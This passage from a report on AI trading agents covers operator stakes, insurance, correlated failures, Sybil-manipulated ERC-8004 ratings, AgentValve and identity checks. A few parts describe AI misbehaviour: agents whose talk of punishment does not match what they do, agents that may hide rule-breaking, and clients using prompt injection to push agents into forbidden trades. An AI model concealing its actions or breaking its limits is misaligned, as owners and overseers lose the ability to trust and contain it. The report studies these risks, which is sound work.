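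A model's statements about punishment can also be a poor guide to its behaviour. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compared models' statements about shortcuts with their behaviour as agents. DeepSeek and Qwen were the most likely to mention getting caught when they refused to take a shortcut, yet reminding them that they could be caught did not change their behaviour. The reminder only announced surveillance, so it did not test the effect of a financial penalty.

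Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a trading agent learned that its operator had a stake. A good test could borrow from *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), which gives purchasing agents a request and warns them of a possible fine. Its standard warnings range from a $2,400 fine described as "unlikely but possible" to a $7,200 fine described as "likely". A test for trading agents should vary the amount and the likelihood separately to distinguish their effects on behaviour. It should also check whether the agent breaks fewer rules or just hides more of what it does.

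Until someone runs such a test, owners should treat a stake as an incentive for the operator and rely on the vault's limits to contain the model's errors.

### Idle capital, false alarms and falling prices

If the operator could otherwise earn 5% a year on its money, a $4,700 stake costs it about $236 a year. That is nearly a quarter of the $1,000 fee it earns from the vault, which is tolerable. The $157,000 stake would cost about $7,900 a year, almost eight times the fee.

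Gatta and colleagues suggest paying interest on the stake or using an asset that has few other uses. Both make honest work cheaper. But an asset with few other uses may also have few buyers, and the owner needs to be able to sell it after a violation.

False alarms are a bigger problem. An honest operator also loses its stake if the verifier wrongly rules against it, so honesty saves it less than the basic formula implies. If q is the chance of a false alarm and there are no future earnings at risk, the condition becomes

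G ≤ (p − q) × S

In the same tests, verifiable agent insurance raised false alarms in 6.7% of clean runs. If that were the monthly rate for a vault, the necessary stake would rise only from about $4,700 to $5,300. But an honest operator that lost its whole stake at each false alarm would lose an average of more than $4,200 a year on a vault that earns it $1,000 a year. Those losses would stay below $100 a year only if the contract wrongly slashed the operator no more than about once in 600 months, and only a very clear rule is likely to be that reliable.

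High stakes also favour large firms. A newcomer with 20 small clients may run a good agent but lack $94,000. Alston and colleagues note that blockchain participants can leave freely, unlike citizens who face criminal penalties. If penalties are too harsh or unpredictable, careful operators may leave first because they have other ways to earn a living.

A small operator can fund its deposit through restaking, but this weakens deterrence because outside investors bear the loss. If the operator supplies only $470 of a $4,700 stake, its own expected loss from the penalty is about $300, against a possible gain of $3,000. The investors must either watch the operator or charge it enough after a violation to make cheating unprofitable. The contract should at least take the operator's own money first.

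A stake can also lose its value when the owner most needs it. If the operator deposits $4,700 in a token that then falls by 60%, the remaining $1,900 deters only frauds worth up to about $1,200. For the stake to still be worth $4,700 after such a fall, the operator would have to deposit about $11,800 at the start. A token issued by the operator is a particularly bad choice, because news of the fraud would probably ruin its price before anyone could sell it. A stablecoin largely avoids this problem, but it usually costs more to lock up because the operator could easily lend it out.

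### Staged claims

An operator can also recover its stake by filing claims against itself. In Hua and colleagues' system, a provider that finds a reliable way to make its agent break a promise can open sessions under other names, trigger the violation and file claims until the reserve is empty.

Normally, the provider has to retire a promise and wait 30 days before withdrawing its reserve. Staged claims let it bypass that wait. Clients can check the reserve on the blockchain before starting a session, but the provider can still drain it before they file a claim.

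The contract pays claims in the order users file them, so the provider cannot jump ahead of a victim who has already filed. Later victims join a queue and get paid only if someone adds to the reserve. Hua and colleagues argue that the provider can empty the reserve with its own claims only once, because everyone can see that it is empty and the provider's reputation suffers. The loss of reputation would do little to deter a provider that intended to disappear.

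A separate stake for each vault can protect owners better, because claims from other vaults cannot draw on it. This ties up more money, since the operator can no longer use one reserve for all its clients. Burning half of every payout would also help, because an operator that drained a $4,700 reserve would recover only $2,350. However, genuine victims would also receive half as much.

Clients can also stage violations to collect the penalty. Hua and colleagues let clients collect even if they tricked the agent with a prompt injection, because they think an agent should keep its promises even under attack. This gives operators a reason to build agents that are harder to manipulate. But if a client can trick an agent into a forbidden trade that loses $50 and then collect a fixed $500, some will do it. Paying clients only the measured loss would remove that incentive.

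### One failure and many claims

All the agents in DX Terminal Pro used the same model. If a fault in such a model made every agent break the same promise, their owners would all file claims at about the same time. Separate, fully funded stakes could cover all the claims, but a shared stake could not. If $20,000 backed 20 vaults and each owner had a valid claim for $4,700, the owners would receive about 21 cents on the dollar.

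Zhang, Cho and Marmolejo-Cossío (2026), in *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking*, study this risk for investment pools that use restaked money to back several services. The services may fail together because they share an operator, a program or a cloud provider. When all the services have the same chance and size of penalty, the variance of total claims, which measures how widely they swing, is proportional to

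E² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × H)

E is the total of all commitments, ρ is the correlation between failures, and H measures how concentrated the commitments are. For ten equal commitments, H is 1/10.

Suppose a pool divides its money equally among ten vaults. If their failures are independent, the expression in brackets is 0.1. If the correlation between failures is 0.3, the expression is 0.37, so the variance is 3.7 times as high. At that correlation, adding more vaults cannot bring the expression below 0.3, because it does not remove the risk of vaults failing together.

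If the pool's full balance backs each of the ten vaults, E is ten times as large and the variance 100 times as large as when the balance is divided among them. Adding vaults then increases the risk instead of spreading it. EigenLayer avoids this by keeping portions of stake separate, but two services can still fail at once.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated four pools that competed for rewards from twelve services. When failures had strong common causes and the rules allowed full reuse of the money, the pools earned 2.47 times as much as when they had to divide it, but the average claim in the worst 1% of cases was 3.77 times as large. The pools committed about four times their capital, which was less than the rules allowed.

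In a second simulation, competition raised the total commitments of four pools to 7.8 units on four units of capital, compared with 6.4 units when a planner maximised their combined benefit. Each pool had an incentive to promise more because doing so took rewards from the others. The simulations used invented markets and no AI agents, so they show how reusing capital can go wrong, but not how often agents will fail together.

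### Insurance instead of individual stakes

A pool of insured operators needs much less capital than individual stakes if their failures are independent. Suppose 100 operators each have a 2% chance per year of causing a $4,700 claim. Individual stakes would lock up $470,000. On average, two operators would cause a claim each year, and there is a 99.6% chance that no more than six would, so a fund of $28,200 could pay every claim in almost any year. Each operator would pay $94 a year for its share of the expected claims, plus the insurer's costs and profit, compared with about $236 for locking up its own stake.

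The saving disappears if all the operators use the same model and it fails. The fund would then face up to $470,000 in claims with $28,200 to pay them. An insurer could limit how many of its clients depend on any one model, or charge clients more for using a popular one. Zhang and colleagues mention insurance premiums as one way to make pools pay for the common risks they add.

Insurance also deters less than a stake. Suppose that a proven violation triples an operator's premium from $94 to $282 for five years. The operator pays $940 extra, which at a p of 63.6% deters only gains of up to about $600. An insurer can refuse to cover deliberate fraud, but if it refuses to pay, the victim gets nothing. It would do better to pay the victim and recover the money from the operator, though this is again a problem if the operator is anonymous or has no money.

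The two can work together. The operator could put up the first $4,700 for each vault, and a pool could cover larger losses, such as those from a false reference price. The operator would still have a reason to behave within the vault's normal limits, and the owner would have some protection if those limits failed. The pool could also inspect an operator's software before insuring it, which few individual owners can do.

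By Shavell's argument, such insurance might have to be compulsory. An operator with nothing beyond its deposit has little reason to pay for protection against larger claims, since it could leave them unpaid. Owners could refuse to hire uninsured operators, or a marketplace could exclude them. Premiums would still be hard to set, because agents have a short loss history and even that may not predict a new model's losses. Hua and colleagues have not worked out how to price promises or how much capital the reserves should hold.

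## Can reputation work when new identities are cheap?

An operator with a good record can offer a smaller stake, but only if its identity is hard to replace. In the earlier calculation of when a single betrayal is profitable, operators of every size cheated when a new identity was free.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied a large population of players who meet at random and can change their names, so a player who has cheated can return as a newcomer. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players for a while. This discourages cheaters from starting again, but it also penalises honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium in their game sustains significantly more cooperation. An owner who starts every unknown agent at $500 a day is imposing dues of this kind.

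A dishonest party can also use many names at once. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority this is always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions such as everyone having equal resources. An operator can use these false participants, called Sybil identities, to praise its own agent or attack a competitor's.

### Who registers under ERC-8004

ERC-8004, the standard for agent identities and ratings, has put both problems to a large public test. Researchers at Imperial College London and four other institutions collected every registration and rating on three blockchains, from the standard's launch in early 2026 to 13 May. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback records:

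| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of a feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

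Most registered identities are not working agents. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a description file. On BNB Smart Chain, most had a valid file but few listed a service. The paper's abstract calls the listed services "live", but its classification tests only whether the file is available, is valid and lists a service, so the share of agents that would answer a request may be smaller than the share that list one.

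Bulk registration makes the totals a poor guide to how many agents are operating. One template, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", accounts for 49,187 registrations, more than a quarter of the total for all three blockchains. Bulk registration isn't always a sign of fraud, though. An account associated with the Nookplot platform received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses.

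### Changing a score for less than a cent

The registry doesn't set a scale for ratings. Some reviewers score from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, and more than 700 records on Base report an agent's revenue. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the two scores were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

The contract's summary function takes a plain average, and reviewers can enter almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single new rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

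Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but an attacker could still add perfect scores. To raise the average of n ratings from m to a target t, the attacker needs

n × (t − m) ÷ (100 − t)

ratings of 100. An agent with a single rating of 80 needs one more to reach 90, while an agent with 20 such ratings needs 20 more. Most agents have so few ratings that the median agent on each blockchain needs only one, which costs about a quarter of a cent on Base. Even 1,000 fake ratings would cost just $2.70 there and $55 on Ethereum.

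Agents' earnings are often small too. Among agents on Base to which the researchers could attribute payments, the median had received $0.70. That is still 259 times the cost of a rating, and an operator hoping to attract a $100,000 vault has far more to gain.

Few reviewers offer evidence that they were customers. At least 98.7% of the records on each blockchain list neither a payment nor a task. The researchers also searched for payments directly and found that, during the study, 93.8% of reviewers on Base made no USDC transfers of the type x402 uses.

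### Finding coordinated reviewers

The researchers looked for Sybil identities by tracing the first funds sent to each reviewer's wallet. A new wallet usually needs some of the blockchain's currency for gas, and the ledger shows who sent it. If one account funded two reviewers, or funded one who then funded another, the method puts them in the same group. It also connects groups on different blockchains when the same address funded them.

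The behaviour of the largest groups supports the researchers' suspicions. On BNB Smart Chain, one account funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents. Those records made up nearly three-quarters of all feedback on the chain, and 73% of the scores were exactly 70. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave perfect scores to ten agents, and 79 made no further transactions.

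Accounts with the same first funder may be controlled by different people. This can happen when they withdraw currency from the same exchange or use the same app, if it pays their first gas fees. The researchers excluded funding by smart contracts, but they don't describe a similar exclusion for exchanges.

Few reviews come with payment evidence, and even then it can be hard to tell whether the reviewer was a real customer. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 713 of the 770 records that declared a proof of payment. Roughly 600 or more of these records point to payments that took place, nearly all through one marketplace's escrow contract. The reviewers may have been fake customers paying their own agents, or real customers whose wallets had a common source of funds.

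The method can also miss an attacker who funds each wallet through a different exchange account, because the wallets then have no common source of funds. The basic rule would probably have missed the 80 wallets on Base, because it ignores funding by smart contracts. The table's percentages of suspicious reviewers are therefore estimates that could be too high or too low.

When the researchers remove the flagged ratings, the scores of agents that still have other ratings don't always fall. On Ethereum, the median drop is 11 points, and almost 16 for agents with a valid file and a listed service. Attackers there may be promoting the agents that clients are most likely to hire. But on BNB Smart Chain, the median score rises by about nine points, so the flagged reviewers were harsher than the rest. The study did not examine whether anyone lost money by relying on a manipulated score.

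### Recommendations for the standard

The researchers recommend six changes:

1. Define a standard test of whether an agent is live, and hide agents that fail it from search results.
2. Give each type of rating a unit and a permitted range, and define one type as the overall rating.
3. Replace the average with a median or something similar, and limit each reviewer's influence. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
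4. Require evidence of a payment or task, or at least show how many ratings have it.
5. Make influence more expensive as the value at stake rises, for example through deposits.
6. Group reviewers by funding source or verified identity, and cap the influence of each group.

The first three changes would make scores easier to understand but would not make fake ratings much more expensive. To control a median, an attacker needs roughly as many ratings as the agent already has. The average rated agent on Base has about four ratings, so an attacker could outvote the existing reviewers for little more than a cent.

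The researchers disclosed their findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard and revised the paper in response to its feedback, which they don't describe. The standard already includes a warning that unfiltered averages are vulnerable to Sybil identities, and its summary function requires the caller to choose which reviewers to count.

Clients who use the ERC-8004 registry still need someone to tell them which reviewers to believe. A defender of ERC-8004 can argue that the registry was only meant to supply raw data, which is a reasonable design for a shared database. Some services have started to calculate their own scores. One of them, Helixa, ignores the raw average for agents on Base, but this only helps clients who use Helixa.

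### Making ratings expensive

An operator can get around a rule that only paying clients may leave ratings by hiring its own agent from a second wallet. If the fake client pays $100, the operator gets the $100 back and loses only the gas fee. Circular payments like this are already common on x402.

The rule works better if a third party keeps part of each payment. If a marketplace charges 5%, a fake $100 job costs the operator $5, or about 1,850 times the current cost of a rating on Base. But honest clients also pay the 5%, and the public evidence may reveal which agents they hire. Several agents may also share a wallet or receive payments through the same escrow contract, which can make it hard to tell which agent a client paid.

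Another option is to weight each rating by the reviewer's deposit. An operator then gains nothing by splitting $50,000 among 1,000 wallets, because the total weight stays the same. But the operator's $50,000 still outweighs 100 honest clients who have deposited $400 each. The operator eventually gets its deposit back, so a month of this influence costs it only about $208 in lost interest at 5% a year.

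A contract could slash the deposits of dishonest reviewers, but someone would first have to prove that a rating was false. That may be possible for a claim that a service was offline, but it is much harder for an opinion that an agent trades well.

### AgentValve

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) replaces the public score with a limit on how much money honest participants can have at risk. Each participant extends a certain amount of trust, measured in money, to others. A payment goes through only if one or more chains of these trust links connect the payer to the recipient and have enough unused trust to cover it.

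For example, suppose honest participants have extended a total of $2,000 of trust to a dishonest operator's agents. The operator can create 10,000 more agents and have them trust each other with millions of dollars. But any payment from an honest participant must still cross one of the links that honest participants extended, which total $2,000. The operator's agents together can therefore put no more than $2,000 of honest participants' money at risk at any one time.

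A payment works like this:

1. The payer's software looks for a route through the network. This happens off the blockchain, where searching is cheaper.
2. A smart contract checks the route, makes the payment and reserves the trust along the route so that no other payment can use it.
3. If the payer is satisfied, the contract releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link from the payer to the agent, worth the amount of the payment.
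4. If the payer reports a problem, the reserved trust disappears permanently. If the payer doesn't respond by the deadline, anyone can have the contract release the trust without adding a new link.

A new agent has no links, so it buys its first one from a "trust root", a participant that the system treats as honest. A link worth $100 costs $100, which the agent never gets back.

The guarantee covers the money at risk at a given moment, not total losses over time. A cheat could pay $100 to enter and then do ten $100 jobs well for ten different clients. Those jobs would add $1,000 of trust, so the cheat could then take $1,100 without delivering anything. Clients who don't notice a problem before the deadline may also lose money repeatedly, because the contract makes the trust available again. This is a particular problem in trading, where an owner may need months to recognise a bad agent.

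Dishonest clients can also file false complaints to destroy trust between honest participants. AgentValve limits this damage to a multiple of what those clients have paid honest agents. If routes have at most six links, clients who have paid $100 can destroy at most $500 of trust. The attackers may end up spending less than $100, because an agent could refund the payment. Attackers can also block other people's payments by repeatedly reserving trust and letting the deadline pass, a problem that Zhang and colleagues leave to future work.

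A prototype of AgentValve ran on a network of 1,055 participants and 1,628 links, built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. Adding 10,000 Sybil identities left the amount at risk at its original limit. Under two simple systems that totaled positive reviews or reported payments, the amount grew 10,000-fold. This result is reassuring but unsurprising, since AgentValve's design rules out such growth.

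This protection also blocks some ordinary payments. In tests, AgentValve allowed 13 of 100 sample payments under the tightest limits on routes and 50 under the loosest. Forty-four of the 100 could not have gone through under any limits, because the network contained too little trust. In artificial networks with more links, AgentValve allowed up to 100% of payments. A payment over a single direct link cost about $0.04 to $0.21 in gas.

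AgentValve controls payments, and an owner could use the same idea to limit how much an agent may trade. But the existing network would not support much trading, because its median link was worth about $12.

### Advertising the lucky agent

A trading agent can have a misleading record even if every rating is honest. Anyone can calculate its profit from the ledger, and no reviewer can invent it, but profit over a few months depends heavily on luck.

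Suppose an operator runs 100 agents with no skill, each with an even chance of making a profit in any month. The expected number that make a profit five months running is

100 × (½)⁵ ≈ 3

There is a 96% chance that at least one agent will have no losing months. The operator can close the others and advertise that agent's record.

An operator can guarantee such a record on an exchange that lets traders bet on falling prices. The operator starts with 32 agents and has half bet that a token will rise and half that it will fall. Each month, the operator drops the losers and splits the winners into two equal groups that make opposite bets. After five months, one agent is left that has won every bet. If each bet is $1,000, the gains and losses cancel out, so the operator pays only the trading costs. At 0.1% per bet, the 62 bets cost $62.

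None of the repairs described so far would expose this scheme, because the trades are real, there are no fake reviews, and the surviving agent has paid its dues.

Five profitable months are weak evidence of skill, even without hidden agents. Suppose one agent in 20 is skilled and makes a profit in 60% of months, while the others do so in 50%. After five profitable months, the probability that an agent is skilled rises from 5% to only about 12%. If the operator may have picked the agent from a group of 100 because of its record, that record is almost no evidence of skill.

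Requiring a longer record helps, but it also excludes good agents. To bring the expected number of unskilled agents that pass by luck below 0.05 in a pool of 100, the owner would have to require 11 profitable months in a row. A skilled agent would manage that only about 0.4% of the time.

Counting profitable months can also hide large risks. An agent that gains 2% in 19 months out of 20 and loses 40% in the other month loses money on average, but it still has a 77% chance of five profitable months in a row.

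An owner could judge an operator much better from the results of all its agents, including those it has closed. A registry could require operators to list every agent before its first trade. But this works only if an operator can't register its losing agents under another name.

### Tying agents to people

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil identities. A central authority gives each participant exactly one identity. In practice, this requires manual or in-person checks, which can be slow and expensive. The authority also has to find and cancel stolen identities.

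In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose linking every agent to a responsible human through a recorded chain of ownership, so that penalties reach the person behind the agent. An operator that abandoned an agent after cheating could not escape its record by creating a new one. If an operator ran 100 agents, an owner could look up all of them before choosing one that had done well by luck. Participants have to trust the system's own registrar to link agents to people correctly.

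Identity checks would also give owners someone to sue. Gatta and colleagues note that these checks help conventional platforms exclude people who misbehave and make it harder for them to return. But an operator could hide behind several companies unless the authority checked who ultimately owned them.

The biggest drawback of compulsory identity checks is the loss of open entry, which some supporters see as a main attraction of blockchains. Someone has to decide which documents are acceptable and whom to exclude. The market becomes more like an ordinary exchange, and people without suitable documents may be unable to take part.

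Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that the real problem is that people can throw identities away. As a compromise that preserves anonymity, they propose "pseudonym parties", which people attend in person to receive one pseudonym each. An operator could then keep its legal name private but could not start again under a new pseudonym. However, an owner would still not know whom to sue, and operators might buy pseudonyms from people who don't need them. In-person events are also inconvenient for a worldwide market.

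A marketplace could make identity checks optional but start unidentified operators with small trading caps and identified operators with larger ones.
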